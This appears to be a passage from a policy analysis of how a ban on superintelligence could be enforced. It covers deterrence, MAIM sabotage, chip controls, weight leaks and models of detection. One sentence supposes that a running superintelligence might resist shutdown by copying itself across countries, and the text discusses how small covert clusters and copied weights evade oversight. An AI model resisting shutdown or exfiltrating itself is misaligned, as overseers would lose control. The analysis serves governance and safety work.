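When someone used a chemical weapon, investigators who could reach the site or the victims identified the chemical within weeks. Secret programs stayed hidden for more than a decade, whether or not the treaty provided for inspections. These are only the violations that were discovered, so the typical delay may be longer.

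Inspections still made a difference. Under the chemical treaty, countries could see that their rivals were destroying their declared weapons. Syria also had to submit a declaration, and inspectors who checked it found problems within about a year. The biological treaty never required the Soviet Union to declare Biopreparat's laboratories.

### Lessons for a ban on superintelligence

Rules based on purpose have continued to apply as technology has changed. The 1972 treaty covers germs altered with techniques invented later, and the 1993 treaty covered Novichoks before its members added them to the list of chemicals subject to inspection. A ban on superintelligence could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a narrower list of things to inspect, which officials could update as methods changed.

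A ban on superintelligence could not copy these treaties' exception for peaceful purposes. Most companies that want to build superintelligence say they want to cure diseases or make people richer, so a ban with this exception would prohibit very little. The law would have to forbid the capability whatever the builder intended.

The requirement that types and amounts fit the stated purpose is more useful. If the medical-imaging company from the earlier example trained its model on billions of tokens of computer code, inspectors could demand an explanation without proving intent.

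The treaties also show how much detection depends on insiders, which supports paying and protecting AI whistleblowers. But Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and ran for sixteen years before a senior scientist defected. If only 500 of them knew enough to expose it, that would be one defector in 8,000 person-years. At the same rate, a covert AI project with 100 staff would produce one about every 80 years. The comparison is very rough, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel and people who feared superintelligence might be much more willing to report a covert project. Still, small projects have fewer potential informants, and AI systems that do the research would reduce the number further.

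The biggest difference from a superintelligence ban is what a violator stands to gain. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable, and soldiers can protect themselves against gas. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its secret germ weapons program, Biopreparat, did little to change the balance of power. Other countries could survive years of cheating, and both treaties continued afterwards. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage would have a much stronger motive to cheat. One that expected to lose control of it would have little reason to build it, but a single government or company that wrongly expected to keep control could cause an irreversible loss.

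Catching violators late would therefore be much less useful under a ban on superintelligence. Assad's hidden chemical weapons did not save his government, and Syria's new government could still start destroying them twelve years later. A project that stayed hidden for that long might already have built a superintelligence that nobody could destroy.

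## Punishing or stopping violators after they are detected

Once a government has found a violation, it can punish the people responsible, stop the project, or both. Most criminal law relies on punishment to discourage other people from committing the same crime. The threat of punishment would be much weaker against someone who expected to succeed in building superintelligence, so a ban would depend mainly on stopping projects before they finished.

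### How penalties discourage crime

The standard theory treats an offender as someone who compares costs and benefits. Let p be the chance of getting caught, L the penalty and G the gain from the crime, with L and G in the same units. The penalty deters the offender when

pL > G

Suppose an engineer could get rich by secretly training a forbidden model, and would accept two years in prison for the money. The sentence is 20 years, the maximum in the American bill. If the police catch one such engineer in twenty, the expected sentence is one year and the engineer goes ahead. If they catch three in twenty, it rises to three years and the engineer obeys the law. The government could also reach three years by raising the sentence to 60 years while still catching one in twenty. Durlauf and Nagin, an economist and a criminologist, compare policies by holding the expected sentence constant and asking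 which mix of policing and prison costs least.

The evidence favors catching more people over punishing them more harshly, although the formula treats the two policies as equally good deterrents. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which restates his 2013 review of the research, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the harshness of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of the 2013 review, calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

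Nagin relies most on five studies of imprisonment. In a randomized trial, the threat of imminent jail made people pay overdue fines, even when the jail term was short. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more, cut arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 percent, though the extra prison time probably cost far more than the prevented crimes. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of teenagers who had just become old enough to be tried as adults found no clear drop in crime. Nagin infers that making a short sentence longer can deter people, while adding years to a long one does little to deter them.

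The certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, probably in part because someone who is arrested can lose a job and the respect of friends whatever the sentence. Tyler (2024) also ranks certainty first and severity last, with the speed of punishment in between. Nagin is less sure about speed, since some people would rather get a prison term over with.

This research covers ordinary crimes, and an engineer planning a secret AI project would probably think harder about the risks than a car thief does. But the engineer would also have a well-paid career to lose, so the finding about certainty may apply even more strongly to such people.

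### Why the theory fails for superintelligence

The first formula assumes that offenders keep the gain even if they get caught, like a thief who has already spent the money. Someone whose AI project the police shut down in time would get nothing. Such an offender has a chance p of suffering the penalty and a chance 1 − p of enjoying the gain, so the law deters only if

p > G / (G + L)

The table measures the gain by the number of years in prison the offender would accept in exchange for it.

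| Gain | Chance of being stopped needed with a 20-year sentence | With a 40-year sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 9% | 5% |
| 20 years | 50% | 33% |
| 200 years | 91% | 83% |
| 2,000 years | 99% | 98% |

The last row represents someone who would risk almost anything to succeed. A person who expects superintelligence to cure every disease or to make its owner the most powerful person alive might well take that risk. Doubling the sentence nearly halves the required chance in the first row but lowers it by only one percentage point in the last.

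Such a person may also expect to escape punishment by succeeding, because no court could imprison someone who controlled a superintelligence. Only the chance of being stopped before finishing would then deter them. If the system escaped control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish the builder or compensate the victims.

Penalties would still deter the people who might help an illegal project's leader. An investor, a chip dealer or a junior engineer has much less to gain than the leader, so a real chance of prison could persuade most of them to refuse. Penalties would become less effective as projects need fewer chips and AI systems take over the research, because the leader would then need fewer helpers.

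### How quickly inspectors would have to act

The timing can be put into a simple model. Suppose a secret project takes T months, inspectors who are equally likely to find it in any month need D months on average, and governments then need R months to stop it. If T is greater than R, the chance of stopping it in time is

1 − e^(−(T − R)/D)

If a project takes two years, detection takes one year on average and the response takes three months, governments have an 83 percent chance of responding in time. According to the earlier table, that would deter someone who considers the gain worth 20 years in prison, but not someone who considers it worth 200. If the project takes only six months, the chance falls to 22 percent. If it takes three months or less, governments can never respond in time.

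Raising the chance to 99 percent would require finding the two-year project in about four and a half months on average, and the six-month project in about three weeks. By comparison, the Soviet germ weapons program stayed hidden for 16 years. Three years into a treaty, a hidden training run on 16 chips could take as little as 67 days, even at the older estimate of algorithmic progress. The research before that run would probably take longer and give inspectors more time, unless the group already had a good method.

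### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The case of He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, shows how punishment works when an individual breaks a widely shared rule. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using such embryos to start a pregnancy but set no criminal penalty. Twin girls were born in the fall of 2018.

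The public learned of the work on November 25, when *MIT Technology Review* reported that He had entered the trial in a Chinese registry. He then announced the births in online videos, days before a gene-editing conference in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of his plans or the pregnancy. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none exposed him before the twins were born. He left a public record because he wanted recognition, whereas a covert AI project would avoid leaving one.

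In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of practicing medicine illegally, since China had no specific law against what he had done. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court also confirmed the birth of a third gene-edited child.

China then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo. The law took effect in March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Scientists and ethicists from seven countries had already called for a worldwide moratorium, and advisers to the World Health Organization later recommended a confidential way to report illegal experiments.

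The response to He Jiankui's editing of human embryos seems to have discouraged imitators, at least for several years. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019 but apparently dropped them after Russia's health ministry called such work premature. Most scientists already opposed these experiments, and there was little money in them, so it is hard to credit the prison sentence in particular. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon returned to gene-editing research. By 2025, American startups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

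Nobody could reverse the genetic edits in the three children, but society can tolerate that kind of failure because the violation affected only a few people and left time to pass a better law. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence might leave no opportunity to correct the failure.

### Attacks on Iran's nuclear program

A court can imprison a scientist like He Jiankui, but it cannot punish a government that protects its own project. Other governments used force against Iran's nuclear program. Iran says the program is peaceful, while Israel accuses Iran of seeking a bomb.

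Attackers killed six scientists linked to Iran's nuclear program before June 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The last was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the country's nuclear weapons effort. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility.

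On June 13, 2025, Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear scientists and facilities, and the United States soon joined in. The think tank identified 19 people killed in the 12-day campaign. Israel named eleven of them as senior nuclear scientists, with an average age of 60 and skills that included explosives and computer simulation. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing also destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran.

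Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. In Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), Israel's ambassador to France says the killings set the program back by "quite a number of years". The European Leadership Network's *Significant achievements yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved* also puts the setback from the strikes at several years. But Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that early intelligence assessments suggested the setback might be only months. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar quoted in NIAC's *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, thought Iran could make a bomb from what survived in less than a year.

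These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding large enrichment plants could take years, but making a single bomb requires much less. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, to about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program. If Iran had not decided to build a bomb, nobody can say how long the attacks delayed one.

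Experts also disagree about whether killing scientists destroys knowledge. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expects less qualified successors to finish the work eventually, using the surviving blueprints. The Institute for Science and International Security replies that a secretive program may keep its most important knowledge in a few people's heads. It adds that Israel destroyed a copy of Iran's weapons archive, and that Israel's threats against a much larger group of scientists may deter recruits. The Institute's argument, like MacKenzie and Spinardi's about tacit knowledge, would not apply to AI systems that do research.

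### What happened in 2026

A new war began on February 28, 2026, and strikes hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. WHMI's *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm uranium expertise reaching black market* reports that the dead included Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of Iran's defense research organization. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that by May, the same American think tank judged that the attacks had significantly damaged Iran's ability to develop a weapon.

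Most of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the US-Israeli strikes. Experts believe much of it is at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a June memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute the uranium. In October the US and Iran had still not agreed on how to end the war, and quiet talks continued in November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

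The attacks also left inspectors knowing less. Before June 2025 the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Seventeen months later it still could not visit the bombed ones or check the uranium. It had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

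AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens more attacks. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) says Western governments call this "stonewalling". Whoever is right, a government that bombs one AI project could lose the inspections it needs to find another.

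Bombs can do only limited damage to well-protected sites. In September the Pentagon was hurrying to test weapons that might penetrate deeper than those it had dropped on Iran's main enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026). Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear policy expert, raises another objection in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*. He thinks the war set back Iran's capabilities but left its rulers more determined to build a bomb.

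### Legal and moral objections

International humanitarian law bans the deliberate killing of civilians. Some legal scholars think this rule might not protect scientists who belong to the armed forces or take a direct part in hostilities. Steven David, a political scientist, considers the Iranian scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a hostile government build weapons. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law, said shortly after the 2025 killings that outsiders knew too little about the scientists' work to reach a conclusion.

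The strikes also killed people who had nothing to do with weapons. One attack killed the 17-year-old son of a scientist who died in a later strike, according to Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war. Airwars also documents a strike on a home that killed a scientist and his wife and injured their daughter. The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 dead and found no evidence linking eight of them, including a scientist's wife, to the weapons program.

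Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, asked where a policy of killing scientists would stop, and whether physics students would be next. The problem would be worse in AI, where most researchers are civilians at private companies and the same skills have many harmless uses. Killing researchers would also discourage others from reporting violations, since a report could get colleagues and their families killed.

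Bombing facilities may also be illegal. The UN Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and many lawyers say this does not permit attacks on a threat that may be years away. Before the 2026 war, nuclear experts warned in the Arms Control Association's *Renewed U.S. Military Attacks on Iran Not Justified on Nonproliferation Grounds* that new strikes on Iran would violate American and international law.

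### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people expect major powers to use similar methods against each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

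Their argument starts from the danger to rivals. A country that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore want to sabotage the project before it finished, and fear of sabotage might keep a country from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
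2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the model, its training data or the training process.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

They also want governments to make the steps and their triggers clear in advance, so that a rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Countries could build data centers far from cities and let rivals verify what happens inside them.

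*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) bases its case for sabotage on frontier projects needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore depends on data centers that rivals can see. The essay compares MAIM with American action against Iran.

### The dispute over MAIM

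In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that countries could observe one another's progress well enough. A government with poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM would at least encourage countries to accept inspections. Even if they are right, this doesn't make hidden projects easier to detect.

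David Abecassis, who helped Scher and colleagues draft the MIRI treaty, argues that rivals might not have time to react, because once AI systems do all the research, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give months to years. The treaty draft also mentions months or a few years. Even a few months would be enough only if rivals detected the change early and had already prepared an attack.

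Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, suggest that a country threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, since sabotage would only take away what it would have to give up by obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can be useful without stopping every attempt, because protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time away from research, and a country that kept going despite warnings would reveal its intentions.

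The RAND objection is stronger for cheap projects. If sabotage is the only penalty, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success times the gain exceeds the project's cost. If a government values success at $500 billion, a $50 billion project is not worthwhile when rivals have more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. For a $500,000 cluster, that chance would have to exceed 99.9999 percent.

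The forecaster Peter Wildeford criticizes the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether one country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out.

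Other critics say MAIM lacks a clear line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as that line, and argue that some ambiguity can help, as it does in deterring cyberattacks on power grids. But companies are automating their research gradually, and a rival would struggle to tell from outside when humans no longer made any of the important decisions.

### When a project needs few chips

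A data center with 100,000 H100s uses well over 100 megawatts, so satellites and electricity records can help reveal it. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that use at most about 20 kilowatts, as much as 15 to 20 average American homes. The owner could put them in an office basement, and bombing the wrong basement would kill people without stopping the violator.

Spying and sabotage by insiders would still be possible, as would cyberattacks on a cluster connected to the internet, but all of these require finding the project first. MAIM would therefore offer little protection against small projects, though it might still discourage governments from building the enormous data centers that give the fastest progress.

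If the project is in a country that supports the ban, police can raid the building and seize the equipment. A raid is far safer than a military strike and can happen within hours of a court order. Enforcement is harder when a government runs or protects the project. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and visa bans, and let treaty members disrupt the work if those failed. But sanctions usually take much longer to work than a small training run takes to finish.

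Informants would matter most in that case. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Israel has offered Iranian informants rewards and safety. Informants also face high risks. Iran hanged a scientist in August 2025 for allegedly giving Israel information, according to Iran International, and moved many of the surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses.

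### After someone has copied a forbidden model

Stopping a project may not be enough if it has already produced a model. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. At one gigabit per second, someone could send the file abroad in an hour and a half.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model. About a week later, someone posted a public link to the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the model and kept sharing it. LLaMA was not dangerous enough for police to track and remove every copy, but even a determined search could not have shown that none remained.

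The best chance to prevent this is before the first copy leaves. A monitored data center could limit outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, so that sending the same file would take about six days and guards might notice. It could also encrypt the model and keep the key inside the chips, so a stolen file would be useless without the key. A covert project would probably not take either precaution against its own staff.

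After a raid, investigators could use computer logs and interviews to trace where the files went. An amnesty might persuade some recipients to hand over their copies, though nobody can prove that they kept no others. Websites could block files that exactly match a known copy, much as they block known images of child abuse, but a little further training changes the file enough to avoid a match.

Governments could then try to control the chips that run the model. Monitored data centers could refuse to run it, and inspectors could check other services for its typical answers. But the treaty's unmonitored allowance of 16 H100s would be enough to run a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what DeepSeek-R1 needs at one byte per parameter. Reducing the allowance would help only if owners surrendered chips they already had.

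These measures make sense for a forbidden model that falls short of superintelligence. Such a model might help a small group do AI research, but people could still find some of the copies and slow the group down. Governments could also prepare for what the remaining copies can do, for example by fixing the software flaws that a hacking model finds.

A superintelligence that was already running might resist shutdown by copying itself to computers in many countries before anyone noticed. Governments could cut power to every large data center, but this would severely disrupt hospitals, banks and other users, and any copies on small clusters would keep running.

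## Whether several measures together could keep a ban in force

No single measure could keep a ban on superintelligence in force for decades, but several together might if they do not all fail for the same reason.

The table compares ten controls that governments, scientists or companies have tried. It leaves out the MIRI treaty and the two superintelligence bills because none of them has taken effect.

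| Control | What was scarce | People who mattered | How violations came to light | How long it held | Why it weakened or ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy about bomb design | Plutonium and enriched uranium | 50 to 80 expert designers | Decoded messages, a newspaper | Soviet bomb four years after the American one | Spies, independent discovery |
| US controls on cryptography | Almost nothing | A few dozen researchers | Open publication | Research: hardly at all. Exports: until 2000 | Commercial demand, foreign products |
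| Recombinant DNA pause | Equipped laboratories | A small field | None known | Seven months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| US funding limits on virus research | Federal grants | About 20 projects at first | Mostly scientists' own reports | First pause: three years | Vague definitions, new governments |
| Grants to ex-Soviet weapons scientists | Bomb material, experience | Tens of thousands | One suspected case, still disputed | 21 years in Russia | Russia withdrew |
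| AI companies' limits on distillation | Access to strong models | Staff at a few rival companies | Patterns of use | Copying never stopped | Resellers, new accounts |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little besides skill | Over 30,000 in Biopreparat | A defector | Soviet Union broke it almost at once | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Some ingredients | Unknown | Samples from victims, a new government | Declared stocks gone by 2023, but Syria hid others | No challenge inspections |
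| China's rule on edited embryos | Specialist skill | A few scientists | The violator's own publicity | 15 years | No criminal penalty |
| Attacks on Iran's nuclear program | Enriched uranium | Some senior scientists | Inspections, spying | Delays of months to years | Uranium survived, inspectors lost access |

Secrecy about bomb design probably worked better than the controls on cryptography research partly because bomb materials were scarce. Researchers' agreement about the danger seems to have mattered more than how few of them there were. Cryptography and recombinant DNA were both small fields, but most cryptographers rejected the government's warnings, while the biologists had raised the alarm themselves.

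Routine inspection exposed few of these violations. Most came to light through defectors, victims or the violators' own publicity, and a secret AI project might produce none of these in time. Governments also ended some controls themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says a halt must survive political change better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years.

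### How much time slower progress buys

A simple model shows how long a ban might keep dangerous AI off home computers. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, a hundred times the MIRI treaty's cap. A home machine that manages 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so the capability is about 30,000 times out of reach. If the compute needed used to fall threefold each year, a year-long run at home becomes possible after

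t = ln(30,000) / (s × ln 3)

years, where s is the speed of progress under the ban as a fraction of its old speed. The 16 H100s that the treaty lets anyone hold unmonitored start much closer, with a gap of about 500.

| Speed of progress under the ban | Home machine | 16 H100s | Time lost to one sevenfold jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 9 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| One third | 28 years | 17 years | 5 years |
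| One tenth | 94 years | 56 years | 18 years |

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes a similar guess that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if research on chips and methods continues.

Which row applies depends on how progress responds to effort. Suppose a ban cuts research labor by 90 percent, the smallest cut in Scher's guess. If progress falls in proportion, the bottom row applies. But under Cotra's square-root formula, progress falls only to about a third of its previous rate if the remaining researchers have as much compute for experiments as before. Cutting their compute by 90 percent as well brings progress down to a tenth, so a research ban and a compute cap together slow progress more than either would alone.

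The last column shows how much a slow regime depends on avoiding sudden advances. A jump as large as the transformer would equal 18 years of progress at the slowest pace, and between five and six such jumps would close the whole gap without any steady progress.

The model also assumes that home machines never improve. If the same money bought 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the 94 years would shrink to 28, even if methods improved at a tenth of their old speed. At 1.5 times a year, they would shrink to 20. A lasting ban would therefore have to slow improvements in chips as well as methods.

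Some of the other assumptions are just as uncertain. Using the sixfold estimate of past progress shortens every time in the table by about two-fifths. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it takes ten times the assumed amount, it would be another two years at the old pace of progress, or another 21 at the slowest, before a home machine was enough.

Progress could also slow further without new rules. Barnett and Scher suggest that good ideas may get harder to find, that years of secret work inside companies may leave public knowledge far behind, and that illegal groups may lack the resources to catch up.

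### How many secret projects would escape

A second model covers detection. Suppose a secret project takes three years, and inspectors have the same chance of finding it each year. Suppose also that they stop every project they find and the rest succeed. The last column is for ten independent attempts.

| Length of project | Chance of discovery each year | Projects that escape | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
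| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 50% | 1 in 8 | 74% |
| 3 years | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 year | 50% | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 90% | 1 in 10 | 65% |

If inspectors have a 90 percent chance each year of finding any given project, they are almost certain to stop all ten of a group of projects that each take three years. If better methods cut the work to one year, the inspectors will probably miss at least one of the ten.

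A 90 percent chance of discovery is far higher than the record on germ weapons suggests. The Soviet program Biopreparat stayed hidden for 16 years. If that were typical, the yearly chance of discovery would be about 6 percent, and more than 80 percent of projects lasting three years would go undetected. Modern intelligence agencies looking for AI projects might do much better, but the projects could also be much smaller.

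The assumption that every hidden project succeeds is too pessimistic. If only one in five succeeded, the 74 percent in the first row would fall to 22 percent. The assumption that projects escape detection independently is also doubtful, because several might exploit the same blind spot. Such correlation would raise both the chance that all ten are caught and the chance that several escape together.

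Whether a ban holds depends on how many projects try to evade it, as well as on the chance of catching each one. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario about slowing AI down, one commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a large covert project at over 70 percent. At exactly 70 percent, the chance that at least one project escaped detection would be 51 percent with two attempts and 97 percent with ten. The commenter expected few attempts or none, because only the United States and China could hide 100,000 chips and both would be afraid of AI. That reasoning would not apply to projects that needed only 16 chips.

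### What could defeat several measures at once

Most of the measures would weaken at once if AI could do AI research without people, or if a great power secretly broke the agreement.

| Measure | If AI does the research | If a great power cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute cap | Still slows experiments | Misses chips the state has hidden |
| Research ban | Has few people left to deter | Does not bind the state's own scientists |
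| Controls on researchers | Mostly useless | The state protects its researchers |
| Data limits | AI can write new tasks and tests | Do not affect the secret project |
| Law against the capability | Still applies, but does not find the project | Local courts will not enforce it |
| Help for whistleblowers | Fewer people know about the project | Still useful, at great risk to them |
| Sabotage or force | Works only if someone finds the chips | Could start a war |

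Automated research would undo much of the delay in the first model. If AI multiplied the remaining researchers' labor by ten, the home machine would again be about nine years away, unless they lacked enough chips for experiments. Preventing violators from getting the AI models best at research would therefore protect several other measures.

If a great power cheated, other governments might respond by cheating too. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that countries could agree to limit chips and still race to improve AI methods in secret. Each might do so even if it feared superintelligence, because it could not verify that the others had stopped.

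Carlsmith also suggests that a race to superintelligence may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. If both sides think superintelligence could kill them, each might prefer to wait as long as the other also waits. In one of his examples, a country that builds it first faces a 50 percent chance of extinction, while waiting together cuts the risk to 10 percent. But a government that thinks the risk is 1 percent may still cheat, so shared beliefs about the danger help every other measure work.

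Some measures undermine others. Travel limits and secrecy rules make it harder for whistleblowers to report a violation, and military strikes can end the inspections that would reveal the next one. Other measures reinforce each other, such as a law against the capability itself, criminal penalties for people who help a project, and paid protection for whistleblowers. The law makes the project illegal whatever hardware it uses, the penalties make helpers hesitate, and the protection gives them the option of reporting it instead.

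Data filters, limits on distillation and secrecy about existing methods mainly buy time, since someone who gets around them once can share the result.

### Breaking up the chip industry

Commenters on *AI 2040* proposed a more drastic way to gain time by destroying many AI chips and the factories and machines that make them. One estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could use those years to revive the agreement.

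This would fix a weakness in Plan A, the scenario's recommendation. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, mainly by holding back better methods while companies keep adding chips. *Plan A*, a list of ideas for further work on the proposal, mentions Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect them to dangerous research if the rules broke down.

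But the AI Futures Project points out that destroying the industry would make cheating more rewarding. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of advanced AI, but perhaps a large one in a world that had given it up. Someone who kept improving methods in secret for a decade might then be far ahead of everyone else.

Finding existing chips would be difficult too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could become confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit. If China had the equivalent of ten million H100s, as many as the equivalent of 150,000 could still be missing. The missing chips would matter less as they wore out, provided nobody could replace them.

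### How long a ban should last

The protest group Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a ban that lasts for decades. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a piece from If Anyone Builds It, concludes that it can't, because researchers would probably find methods that need much less computing power eventually, or somebody would get around the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the decades under a ban to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely.

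That plan needs a long ban. If the first children with enhanced intelligence were born five years into it, they would be only 23 when the first model's 28 years ran out. Carlsmith also expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. He would rather use a pause for safety research, much of it done by AI.

Safety research could shorten a ban. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that people studying today's models might learn how to make AI far more efficient long before they learn how to make it safe.

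Barnett and Scher, both at MIRI, want a halt to last as long as necessary, whether years, decades or centuries. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use chip controls to prevent catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades, because it could not verify a ban on research into better methods. He adds that the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

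The AI Futures Project also thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre expects caps on computing power to become harder to maintain and perhaps irrelevant. He thinks governments would then need rules based on risk or capability, but he still supports caps because they would give society time to prepare.

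Delay also carries risk. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilization, such as an engineered pandemic. Over a 30-year ban, that adds up to about 3 percent. If safe superintelligence would remove this danger, another year of delay is worthwhile only when it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

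The standard is higher for someone who cares only about people alive today. About 0.75 percent of them die each year, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2026 that, from this point of view, a pause should generally last a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and accepts a longer delay.

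### Whether light controls could be enough

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, supporters of a ban have also debated how much control it would take. One side thinks modest rules could work for a century or more. Governments would stop large investments in new methods, block papers that described big savings in compute, and make expensive AI chips run only approved code, much as game consoles do. Social stigma would discourage most of the remaining research.

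The other side replies that a breakthrough might come from theory or small experiments, which need little investment. Many more people would want to study AI on their own than have ever wanted to design bombs at home. Nuclear rules leave a similar gap for early research on new ways to enrich uranium.

The disagreement is mostly about whether small groups can produce important ideas. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear only at large scale, light controls could work for a long time. But if someone can find another sevenfold improvement using only a few chips, that one discovery could make the controls fail 18 years sooner.

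In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander lists the burdens Plan A would impose and finds them modest. Chip makers and data centers would have to register and undergo inspections, which he compares to the rules for factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. Companies could no longer train new models that anyone could download. Governments might also have to tax consumer hardware until manufacturers redesigned it so that it could not train AI.

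Alexander's list covers a plan that ends around 2040 and mostly leaves home computers alone. He can leave them out because Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. If progress cut that share to a third each year, it would be nearly 20,000 times smaller after nine years. A ban that failed to slow progress would then have to control ordinary computers or accept the risk that someone would train a dangerous model on them.

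### The cost in liberty of a permanent ban

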